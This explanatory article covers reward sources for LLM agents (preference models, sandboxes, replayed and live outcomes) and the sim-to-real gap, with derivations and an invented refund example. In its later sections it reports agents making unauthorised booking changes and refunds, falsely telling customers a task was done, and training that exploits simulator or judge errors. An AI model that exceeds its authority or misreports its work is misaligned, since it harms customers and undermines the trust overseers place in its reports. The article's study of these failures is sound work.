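# Real-world outcomes versus simulations as the training signal for LLM agents, and the sim-to-real gap

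## Three sources of reward for an LLM agent

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text one token, or word fragment, at a time. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools, so that some of what it writes triggers actions, such as looking up an order, sending an email, buying a share or paying out a refund. Developers usually build such agents in two stages. They first train the model to imitate text, including worked examples of the job. Then, in reinforcement learning, they let the model attempt tasks, score each attempt with a number called the reward, and adjust the model so that high-reward attempts become more likely.

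An LLM agent's reward can come from three sources. A preference model, a second network that developers train on people's comparisons between outputs, can rate the attempt. A simulated environment, such as a copied website or a test database, can check whether the attempt ended in the right state. The developer can also wait for the real outcome, such as whether a forecast came true, what a trade earned, or whether a customer came back. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent researchers in the field, have argued for rewards grounded in the world. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for using simulation instead: real interaction is expensive, can do damage, raises privacy problems and cannot be repeated under the same conditions. The drawback of simulation is the sim-to-real gap, which is a policy's performance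 in simulation minus its performance, on the same measure, in the real setting.

### From a reward to a changed model

The policy is the rule that turns what the agent sees into what it does. For an LLM agent, the policy is the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the older vocabulary of reinforcement learning to text: the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, an action is the next token, and the reward is typically zero at every step except the last. An agent's history also contains replies from outside, such as search results, error messages and a customer's answers. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including every action and response.

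Training tries to raise the average reward over rollouts. The standard result says which way to move the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, $J$ for the average reward, $\tau$ for a rollout, $R(\tau)$ for its reward, and $h_t$ for the history the agent saw before it took action $a_t$. For each rollout, the formula takes the small change in the weights that would have made the rollout's actions more probable and multiplies it by the reward. It then averages the results over many rollouts.

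The customer and the database affect the formula only through the rollouts they help produce. How they respond to a given action does not depend on the model's weights, so their terms drop out of the derivation and the developer does not need equations for the outside world. $R$ can be a rating, a pass mark or a figure from the accounts, and the rest of the formula stays the same. However, the developer needs new rollouts after the weights change, because the average is over attempts by the current version of the model (on-policy data), and earlier attempts came from a slightly different version.

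For an agent that handles refunds or trades, "loss" can mean either lost money or the quantity that the training software minimises. A financial loss is an event in the world, and it enters training as a negative reward. Programmers get the training loss by putting a minus sign in front of the expression they want to maximise. Its slope at the current weights gives the right direction for updating them, but its value does not measure how well the agent performs, so it can fall while the agent loses more money. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter on policy optimisation from an introductory course, states, "The loss function means nothing." The figure to watch is the average return, which is the average total reward per rollout.

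### Comparing rollouts of the same task

Multiplying by the raw reward works badly in practice. If every rollout earns between 90 and 100 points, the formula pushes up all of them, and the difference between a good attempt and a poor one gets lost in sampling noise. The usual cure is to subtract a baseline, some estimate of what the agent would normally earn on that task. Yang and colleagues name two methods that dominate current practice. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains an additional network to predict the baseline. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets the baseline by having the agent do the same task several times:

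1. Take one task and run the current model on it $G$ times, which gives $G$ rollouts.
2. Give each rollout a reward $r_i$.
3. Subtract the group's average from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r)) / \text{std}(r)$.
4. Change the weights so that the tokens in above-average rollouts become more probable and the tokens in below-average rollouts less so. A clipping rule limits how far one update can shift the probabilities, and a penalty holds the model near a reference version.
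5. Repeat with the updated model.

Suppose four rollouts of a task earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes no learning signal. *RePO* (2025) lists this among GRPO's weaknesses and says it is worst on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard.

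In the basic version, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the agent's greeting receives as much credit as its decision to pay. GRPO mostly relies on averaging to work out which of many actions caused a later reward, a problem known as credit assignment. The division in step 3 also removes the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward in a group by a hundred doesn't change the advantages. A group whose results differ by pennies can therefore change the weights as much as one whose results differ by thousands of dollars.

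GRPO has the model attempt the same task $G$ times. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs many more samples per prompt than competing methods, because it calculates an attempt's advantage only by comparing it with other attempts at the same prompt. Repeating a maths problem takes only computing time, but a refund desk would have to answer the same customer, in the same mood, 64 times. This is possible in a simulator but not in the real world, which is a large part of why simulated rewards fit current training methods so well.

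### One refund request, scored three ways

The following example is invented, as are all its numbers. An online shop uses an LLM agent to handle refund requests. Its rules allow refunds up to 30 days after delivery. A customer writes on day 34 to say that her $40 kettle has stopped working. In one rollout the agent cites the rule and refuses. In another it apologises and pays the $40. The shop could score these two rollouts in any of three ways:

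| Source of reward | Refusal | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model's score | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Sandbox check of the final database | 1 | 0 |
| The shop's books after sixty days | −$55 | −$22 |

**The preference model.** To build one, developers show people pairs of transcripts, ask which is better, and fit a network $r$ so that its scores predict the answers. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. If the network gives scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ to two responses A and B to the same prompt, then

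$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to make people's choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{win}} - r_{\text{lose}})$ over all pairs. In the kettle case the scores differ by 1.1, and $\sigma(1.1)$ is 0.75, so the model predicts that three people in four would prefer the refund transcript.

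Only the difference between scores is meaningful, because adding ten to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's other assumptions, including that one number can capture a preference and that preferences are never circular, and adds that real data often violate them. In the shop's case, the people who compared the transcripts also saw only the conversations, not what the customer did the next month.

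In a **sandbox**, the shop runs the agent against a copy of its order database, and another language model plays the customer. A script then compares the final state of the database with the state that the rules require. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known check of this kind. It was built to test agents in retail and airline service, but a developer can use the same sort of check as a training reward. Its reward is $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$, where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the annotated goal state, $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, and each is otherwise 0. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle. The agent passes only if that return is the single change it made to the database and its replies include the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

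The check requires each task to have exactly one right answer, so Yao and colleagues had to write each simulated customer's instructions precisely enough to guarantee one. They ran every retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguities. They also acknowledge that a reward of 1 may not be sufficient for success, since an agent might break the rules by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that a check of the final state also ignores efficiency and the quality of the interaction. In the kettle case, the rules forbid a refund after day 30, so the goal state is an unchanged database, and an agent that refuses the refund passes even if it is rude.

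**The shop's books** are one source of reward. Sixty days later, the shop adds up what each choice cost. The refund cost $40, but the customer came back and her later orders brought in $18 of profit, so the net cost was $22. When the shop refused the refund, she disputed the payment with her bank, which took back the $40 and charged the shop a $15 fee, so the net cost was $55.

With only two transcripts to rank, two of the three signals have to agree, and with these figures the sandbox differs from the other two. If GRPO treats the pair as a group of two, the refund gets an advantage of +1 under the preference model and the books, and −1 under the sandbox. The shop's choice of score would therefore determine whether training makes the model more or less likely to give the refund.

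But the books match the preference model only because the refused customer wrote to their bank. If the customer had gone elsewhere without disputing the charge, the refusal would have cost nothing and the books would have matched the sandbox instead. If a refund costs $22 on average, and a refusal costs $55 when there is a dispute and nothing otherwise, refusing is the cheaper policy as long as fewer than 40% of refused customers go to their bank. One customer is almost no evidence of whether the true rate is above or below 40%.

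Real customers are at least this noisy. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment with 1.5 million Uber riders whose trips had arrived late. Some riders got an apology by email, some a $5 coupon, some both and some neither, and the researchers tracked their spending, net of coupons, for 84 days. The 186,584 riders who got neither spent $45.42 on average in the first week, with a standard error of 15 cents, which implies a standard deviation of about $66 across riders. The coupon alone raised the average by 32 cents. By the usual rule of thumb, an experimenter would need something like 670,000 riders in each group to detect a raw difference that small with reasonable confidence. The researchers got a more precise estimate by controlling for each rider's history, and put the first-week effect at about 1.5%. A $40 refund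 is a bigger intervention than a $5 coupon and its effect may well be easier to detect, but a few thousand refunds are still very little data for a training run to learn from.

The same experiment is relevant to the choice of sixty days. Apologies without a coupon seemed harmless or slightly helpful after a week, but their effect was negative by day 84. The choice of when to measure the outcome can therefore change which action earns the higher reward.

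### Live and replayed outcomes

Waiting sixty days for each reward is slow, so the developer may want to use the shop's years of existing records instead. An outcome taken from historical records is called a replayed outcome, and the developer uses it to score an action that the agent never took in the world. A live outcome is one that follows the agent's own action in the world.

Replay is sound when the agent's actions do not affect the recorded outside inputs. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this condition by splitting the situation into a part $x_t$ that the agent affects and outside inputs $\xi_t$ that evolve independently of its actions. The agent's part follows $x_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, \xi_t)$, where $a_t$ is the action and $s_t$ is $x_t$ together with the outside inputs seen so far. If the developer knows $f$ and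 the reward rule, the recorded inputs can be "safely replayed to evaluate any learner policy". In the paper's toy example, a sailor picks one of two routes before knowing the wind. The choice does not affect the wind, so one day's recorded wind is enough to calculate the trip time on both routes. With an east wind, the trip takes 100 on one route and 1 on the other, and with a west wind it takes 50 and 51.

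A forecast fits this pattern almost perfectly, since an agent's prediction doesn't change who wins an election, for example. A very small trade also fits because it doesn't move the market price, but a large order changes the price at which it is filled. Replay also restores the group comparison that GRPO needs, because sixty-four forecasts of one past event can all be scored against the same recorded outcome.

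Stock control falls in between. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) treats a retailer's history as largely independent of its ordering decisions, so any ordering policy can be tested on old data. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) shows a limit of this approach. If the retailer has always concentrated its stock around New York, the records contain only the outcomes of doing so, and a model fitted to them may fail to predict the outcomes of a different regional policy.

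Refunds and sales do not meet the condition. The shop's log shows how a refused customer reacted, but not how she would have reacted to getting her $40 back, which is what the reward is supposed to measure. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) addresses the same problem with clicks at Yahoo, where the log held a reader's response only to the article the site had displayed. Its partial remedy is to have the old system choose at random among $K$ options and keep only the logged events in which the new policy would have made the same choice. The estimate is unbiased, but keeping $T$ events requires logging about $KT$.

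The shop could use this method if it had decided each late refund by coin toss, but few shops do that, and it would have to discard the half of its log where the toss didn't match the agent's choice. An LLM agent also makes far more than one yes-or-no choice. With ten two-way choices in a conversation, about one logged conversation in a thousand would match the agent's choices, and free text would essentially never match.

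Whatever the source of an outcome, a developer can use it to test an agent or to train it. A company that deploys a finished agent to customers and measures how much money it makes, without updating its weights, is testing on live outcomes. Training on last year's resolved forecasts is training on replayed outcomes. A developer trains on live outcomes only when it uses the results of the agent's own actions to update the weights. For example, a month of trading real money is only a live test unless the developer uses the agent's gains and losses to update the model.

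The table below compares the sources of reward for the invented shop. The replay row is for a task where replay is sound, such as forecasting next month's returns.

| Source of reward | Delay | Noise | Cost per rollout | Harm from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | Seconds | Low on repeat scoring; errors are consistent and do not average out | Computing time for the agent and the rater, after paying people for comparisons | None during training |
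| Sandbox | Minutes | The check is exact; the simulated customer's wording varies between runs | Computing time for the agent and the user simulator, after building the database and tasks | None during training |
| Replayed outcome | None, since the result is already on file | The luck of the recorded events, shared by all rollouts of the same task | Computing time, after collecting and cleaning the records | None during training |
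| Live outcome | Sixty days | Very high; one customer's reaction can reverse the ranking | $22 or $55 in the example, plus computing time | A real customer treated badly, and money gone |

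## What the sim-to-real gap is and how errors grow

Roboticists encountered the sim-to-real gap decades before anyone trained an LLM agent. Real robots are slow and wear out, so researchers trained controllers in simulation, but these often failed on real robots. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the reality gap*, tested how much of the problem came from random noise. They built a simulator of a small two-wheeled robot from measurements of its sensors and motors. They then evolved neural-network controllers in it with no noise, the amount measured on the robot, or double that amount, and loaded the results onto the real machine. Behaviour carried over best with the measured amount. For obstacle avoidance, they rated the match between simulation and reality at 8.0 out of 10 with measured noise, 6.2 with no noise and 6.8 with double. These ratings were subjective and based on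 five runs per setting, so the ordering is suggestive at best.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector only on computer-generated images with random, unrealistic textures. They hoped that with enough variety in training, the real world would look like one more variation to the detector. It located real objects to within 1.5 cm. This technique, domain randomisation, is now a standard response to the sim-to-real gap.

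### A gap between two decision processes

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that the LLM field is rediscovering this problem without noticing, and they restate it in the roboticists' terms. Their starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent acting over time. It has five parts:

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma)$$

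$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state, and $\mathcal{R}$ gives the reward. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. For the refund agent, the state includes the order database and what the customer is thinking, as well as the text so far.

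A developer trains the policy $\pi$ in a simulated process $\mathcal{M}_s$ and deploys it in a real one, $\mathcal{M}_r$. In these terms, the sim-to-real gap is

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

where $\psi_s$ and $\psi_r$ are the same measure of performance, taken in simulation and in reality. If an agent resolves 80% of simulated requests correctly and 65% of real ones, its gap is 15 percentage points. The gap belongs to a policy as well as to a simulator, so two agents tested in the same sandbox can have very different gaps. It can also be negative, if real customers turn out to be easier than simulated ones.

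### Four places where a simulator can be wrong

Liu and colleagues trace the gap to four channels, which are observation, action, transition and reward.

The agent never sees the whole state, only observations such as messages and tool replies. A simulated customer writes tidy English and quotes the right order number, while a real one may mistype the number, send a photo of the product, or write in Chinese. Liu and colleagues cite tests by Zheng Luo and colleagues in which switching the user's instructions from English to Chinese raised GPT-5's error rate in calling tools from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but filled in its fields in Chinese where the software expected English. All five models tested made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, which suggests that comprehension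 wasn't the main problem, since there is far less Igbo text on the web.

An action gap arises when the simulated tools differ from the real ones. The sandbox might offer one clearly described refund tool, while the shop's real software might also have another for store credit and an old version of the first with the same name and no description. An agent that learned to choose tools by name can't tell the old version from the current one.

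A transition is what happens after the agent acts. A refund goes through at once in the sandbox, but in a real shop the payment service may time out after it has already sent the money, and an agent that tries again refunds $80 for a $40 kettle. Liu and colleagues concentrate on software failures like this one, but the customer's response is also part of the transition. In Yao and colleagues' benchmark, fixed code determines how the database responds to an action, while the customer's response is sampled from a language model. A developer can copy a database almost exactly but has to guess how customers will behave, and for a refund agent that guess seems likely to be the larger source of error.

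The reward channel covers what the simulator counts as success. Liu and colleagues mostly have in mind costs that training leaves out, such as delay and usage fees. In the shop's case, suppose the simulator assumes that 20% of refused customers dispute the charge with their bank, and the true figure is 60%. At $55 a dispute, an agent that refuses every late request loses $11 per request in simulation and $33 in reality:

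$$G = -11 - (-33) = 22 \text{ dollars per request}$$

An agent that always pays loses $22 either way. The simulator therefore ranks the two agents in the wrong order.

The boundaries between the channels are loose. Missing disputes are an error in the reward if the simulation stops when the chat ends, but an error in the transitions if it continues for sixty days. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which tests tool-using agents under the same four headings, classifies misleading tool descriptions under reward because they bias the agent's choice, though they could as easily go under observations. It is also unsettled which channel matters most. Liu and colleagues say in one place that reward disturbances cause the worst drops in performance, and in another that transitions are often where simulation and reality differ most. Both could be true, since the largest mismatch need not do the most harm.

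### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma is the classic result on how wrong a simulator can be about a whole task if it is slightly wrong at each step. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* while designing an algorithm that explores an unknown environment and builds a model of it along the way. They needed to know when the model was accurate enough to plan with. Their version requires every payoff and transition probability to be within some small $\alpha$ of the truth, and $\alpha$ must shrink with the square of the number of states. This makes it useless for LLM agents, whose states include every possible conversation.

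Later versions remove the number of states. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a short modern proof. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the simulator's reward is never off by more than $\varepsilon_R$ at any step. For transitions, the error is the total variation distance between the true next-state probabilities $P$ and the simulated ones $\hat P$:

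$$d_{TV}(P, \hat P) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{s'} |P(s') - \hat P(s')| \le \varepsilon_P$$

This distance is how much probability the simulator puts on the wrong outcomes. If 10% of refused customers argue back in the simulator and 30% do in reality, the distance is 0.2.

Let $V(s)$ be the total discounted reward that a fixed policy can expect from state $s$ in the real process, and $\hat V(s)$ the same in the simulator. Each equals the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state:

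$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, V(s')$$

Subtracting the simulator's version of this equation leaves a difference in immediate reward, which is at most $\varepsilon_R$, and a difference in what follows. Adding and subtracting the same term splits the second part in two:

$$\gamma \sum_{s'} (P - \hat P)\, V(s') \;+\; \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P \,\big(V(s') - \hat V(s')\big)$$

The first sum is the cost of landing in the wrong state. No state is worth less than 0 or more than $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, so moving $\varepsilon_P$ of probability from one state to another changes the average by at most $\varepsilon_P/(1-\gamma)$. The second sum is the original problem again, one step later. If $\Delta$ is the largest error in value at any state, then

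$$\Delta \le \varepsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\, \varepsilon_P}{1-\gamma} + \gamma \Delta$$

and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma:

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, \varepsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of future steps that still matter. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 100. The horizon is squared in the transition term because there are about 100 steps at which the simulator can send the agent to the wrong state, and each wrong state can reduce the total reward by up to 100 steps' worth. An error in the simulator's reward affects only that step's reward, since the agent's next state is unchanged, so the reward term has only one factor of the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also concludes that errors in a simulator's reward are less serious than errors in its transitions.

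Many LLM agents get a single reward between 0 and 1 when the task ends, such as a pass or fail for handling a refund. A mistake can then lower the total reward by at most 1, however early it comes, so the error in the predicted reward grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that after $H$ simulated steps, each off by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$, this error is at most $\min\{1, H\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}\}$ plus any error the simulator makes in scoring the final state. The error can still grow with the square of the number of steps for agents that earn or lose something at every step, such as one that trades daily.

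The lemma also leaves out differences in observations, one of the four channels. Its transition term covers actions that work differently in reality, because they lead to a different next state. But the proof treats the policy's behaviour in each state as fixed, and a policy that sees the same state through different observations will behave differently. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the bound by adding a separate error for observations.

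### Why the bound rarely helps

If $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward is perfect, and the simulator has a transition error of 0.01 at each step, the lemma allows an error of up to 99, when the highest possible value is 100. A transition error of 0.02 raises the bound to 198, which is uninformative because it exceeds the highest possible value.

Lobel and Parr found where the slack comes from. The proof lets the simulator misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step, for ever, until it has misplaced more than 100%. They tracked the overlap between the real and simulated futures instead. At least $1-\varepsilon_P$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-\varepsilon_P)^t$ is left after $t$ steps, and this shrinks towards zero without ever passing it. Their bound is

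$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_P)}$$

which comes to about 50 and 66 in the two cases above. Nobody can improve on that without assuming more, because Lobel and Parr also built a pair of processes that reaches it exactly. In the real one, the agent sits in a state that pays 1 at every step. In the simulated one, it has a small chance at each step of falling into a second state that pays nothing and has no exit. The worst case is therefore a mistake with no way back. An agent that can apologise and correct its error should do better than the bound, though the mathematics can't say by how much.

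Even the tight version assumes that the simulator's error at every state is as large as its worst error at any state. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a less pessimistic form, which averages the error over the states the policy visits in simulation. For example, a sandbox that handles lost-parcel claims badly doesn't harm an agent that never receives one.

A more basic difficulty for LLM agents is that nobody knows $\varepsilon_P$. Total variation ignores how similar two outcomes are. If the simulated customer writes "Hi, my kettle has stopped working" and the real one writes "kettle dead", it counts the messages as no more alike than two messages on unrelated subjects. Two sources of free text can overlap so little that the distance between them is close to 1, even if none of the differences affect the refund. The lemma is useful for showing how errors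 accumulate, but the shop can't use it to calculate a numerical bound.

### Small errors over a long task

Suppose a task has 50 steps, the agent must get every one right, and each step succeeds 99.5% of the time in simulation but 98% of the time in reality, because real tools time out and real customers are vague. If steps fail independently, the chance of finishing is $0.995^{50}$, or about 78%, in simulation and $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, in reality. The gap grows from 1.5 percentage points per step to about 41 points over the whole task.

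| Steps in the task | Success in simulation | Success in reality | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 98.0% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 95.1% | 81.7% | 13.4 |
| 50 | 77.8% | 36.4% | 41.4 |
| 100 | 60.6% | 13.3% | 47.3 |
| 200 | 36.7% | 1.8% | 34.9 |

The gap peaks at around 92 steps and then shrinks, because the agent starts to fail in simulation as well. A small gap on a very long task can just mean that the agent does badly in both simulation and the real world. On the 50-step task, the actual gap is 41 points. With a per-step transition error of 0.015, the proportional bound for a single final reward allows a gap of up to 75 points, and the overlap argument allows up to 53.

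A real agent's errors are not independent from step to step. An agent that notices a failed payment and checks before retrying keeps the error from ruining the task. One mistake can also make the next more likely. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language models used as simulators, describes a recurring failure called hallucination drift, in which the simulator's replies diverge from those of any real environment as the agent explores states the simulator wasn't trained on. The per-step error then grows during the task, so a calculation that assumes a fixed error rate underestimates the total error.

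### Succeeding every time

A refund desk handles the same kind of request every day, so its owner cares whether the agent gets it right each time. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k to measure this. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The better-known pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can run the tests and keep the attempt that passes, better than customer service, where a customer gets only one attempt.

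To estimate it, run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and compute

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[ \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} \right]$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no failure. With 8 successes in 10 runs, pass^4 is 70/210, or 33%. The obvious shortcut, $0.8^4$, gives 41%, which is too high on average when $n$ is small.

If the 50-step task above is typical and all tasks are equally hard, the chance of two successes in a row is the same as the chance of one success on a 100-step task, which is 61% in simulation and 13% in reality (see the table). The chance of eight in a row is about 13% in simulation and 0.03% in reality.

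Tasks vary in difficulty, though, which changes the result a great deal. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved about 61% of their retail tasks on a single attempt. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be 2%, but they measured about 25%. The model must have solved some tasks reliably and almost always failed others.

So the same average gap can affect reliability differently, depending on how the failures are distributed. Suppose the refund agent's real success rate is 36%. If it has a 36% chance of success on every request, pass^8 is close to zero and no customer can rely on it. If it instead always succeeds on 36% of request types and always fails on the rest, pass^8 is 36%, and the shop can send the types it handles to the agent and the rest to a person.

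*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the benchmark built by Yao and colleagues to study consistency, because errors can accumulate over its long conversations. But repeated runs in a sandbox vary less than repeated real requests. Yao and colleagues hold the customer's instructions and the database fixed, so runs differ only in the wording the two language models produce. Real customers with the same problem also differ in what they want and how patient they are. A high pass^k in simulation is therefore necessary but fairly weak evidence of reliability.

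### Why more training can widen the gap

Everything so far has taken the policy as fixed. Training changes the policy, and it does so using the simulator's score. Rearranging the definition of the gap gives

$$\psi_s(\pi) = \psi_r(\pi) + G(\pi)$$

The simulated score equals real performance plus the sim-to-real gap. An algorithm that maximizes this score can raise it by increasing either one, and it can't distinguish between the two.

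Two of the robot controllers that Jakobi and colleagues evolved did well in simulation because of what the simulator got wrong. In the simulator without noise, one controller always turned exactly ninety degrees and circled the room indefinitely, which earned a high score. The real robot never turns by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off the circuit and hit things because it was blind on one side. In the simulator with double noise, a light-seeking controller came to depend on random jolts to its sensors to drive it forwards. On the real robot, it jittered from side to side and barely approached the lamp.

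The effect doesn't need a cunning agent, or even a simulator with a consistent bias. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it simulation optimisation bias. Suppose the estimated score $\hat J(\theta)$ of each policy $\theta$ is right on average. The best estimated score is still too high on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat J(\theta)\right] \;\ge\; \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\hat J(\theta)\right]$$

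This follows from Jensen's inequality. The policy that scores highest in the simulator is partly good and partly lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to the real world.

In an invented example, a shop trains 100 versions of its refund agent. Their true success rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each simulated score is off by an independent error of the same typical size. Simulated scores then have a standard deviation of about 14 points, and the best of the 100 will usually be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 35 points, above the average. Half of that lead is real, and the rest is simulator error. The gap between simulated score and true success rate is therefore about 18 points for the winner, though it averages zero across all 100 versions. With 1,000 versions, the winner's gap would be about 23 points. Choosing by simulated score still helps, because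 the winner is much better than a typical version, but that score overstates how often it will succeed with customers.

Reinforcement learning goes further than picking from a list, because it builds each new version by moving in whatever direction raises the score. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), which trains research agents on results predicted by a language model instead of running the experiments, states that replacing true scores with predicted ones makes training optimize a surrogate objective, the average predicted score. Early in training, the easiest way to raise that score is probably to get better at the task. Once the easy improvements are gone, exploiting the simulator's errors may be easier. Real performance can then stall or fall while the training curve keeps rising.

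A simulator can also become less accurate as training changes the policy, because a simulator fitted to records has data only on situations that the old policy produced. The survey of model-based reinforcement learning gives a second version of the lemma in which the error includes a term for how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data. Simulated users carry a similar risk. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trains tool-using agents in conversation with a language model that plays the user, and an agent trained this way could learn replies that work on that model but not on real customers.

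A developer can partly limit the damage from selection. Lobel and Parr show that if the simulator misjudges every policy's value by at most $\varepsilon$, the policy that looks best in it is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse in reality than the true best. Muratore and colleagues train on many simulators with randomly varied physics, estimate how far the policy has overfitted to them, and stop when the estimate is low enough. They prove that the expected bias shrinks as the number of simulators grows, but the proof assumes that reality is drawn from the same distribution as the simulators. If every simulated customer is more patient than any real one, adding more simulated customers won't reveal the problem.

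## Training in synthetic environments and how well it transfers

Despite these problems, developers have good reasons to train agents in simulators. The best is that GRPO learns from repeated attempts at the same task, including bad ones, which do no harm in a simulator. In one task from ThinkingBox, Microsoft's set of simulated business workflows, a traveller asks a support agent to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money and told the traveller it was done. In a sandbox, the developer can train on those 15 mistakes and undo them by restoring a database, whereas a real hotel would have to explain an unauthorised refund after the first one.

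Simulators are also fast. A developer can run thousands of copies at once and trigger a rare event, such as a payment that times out halfway, as often as the agent needs to practice handling it.

Training in a simulator can help an agent even if the simulator is not a faithful copy of the world, as long as the habits the agent learns there, such as looking up an order before answering a question about it, also help in the real setting. This condition is much weaker than the simulation lemma's, and it may well hold for many tasks. The experiments in this section give it some support, but they all test agents on benchmarks rather than with real customers or on live systems.

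### Hand-built sandboxes

The most direct way to build a simulator is to write out a whole business by hand. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, describe a fictional online seller of PC parts that their employer, Surge AI, built for this purpose. It has a database of more than 2,500 customers, orders, products, warranties and other records, and 23 tools for reading and changing them. Experts wrote the support tasks, each with a rubric, which is a list of specific things a good answer must get right. In training, the agent attempts each task 16 times, and every attempt gets its own copy of the database. When the agent sends its final reply, a language model checks the reply against the rubric $C$, and the reward is the share of criteria it meets:

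$$r = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}[\text{criterion } c \text{ satisfied}]$$

A reply that meets six of eight criteria earns 0.75, but in testing, Mehta and colleagues count a task as passed only if the reply meets every criterion.

They trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on one pass through 1,000 tasks with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 16,000 rollouts. Its pass rate on 150 unseen tasks from the same fictional company rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, or by about 17 tasks. The model also improved on other groups' tests. Its score rose from 68.7% to 76.1% on the retail part of τ²-bench, the successor to Yao and colleagues' benchmark, and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, whose 108 tasks include managing servers and grading coursework. The number of Toolathlon tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19.

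The Toolathlon result is the most interesting, because those tasks have little to do with selling PC parts. The trained model also took more turns per task there (33.2 on average, up from 27.9), which fits with it having learned to check its work. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the realism of their environment helps explain the transfer. They may be right, but they didn't train the same model on a less realistic version for comparison, which they leave to future work.

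To assign the reward, a language model grades only the agent's final reply and does not check how the database changed during the rollout. Such a judge could easily pass a false reply like one from an earlier ThinkingBox test, in which an agent told a traveller that it had added a request for a quiet room when the booking's special requests field was still empty.

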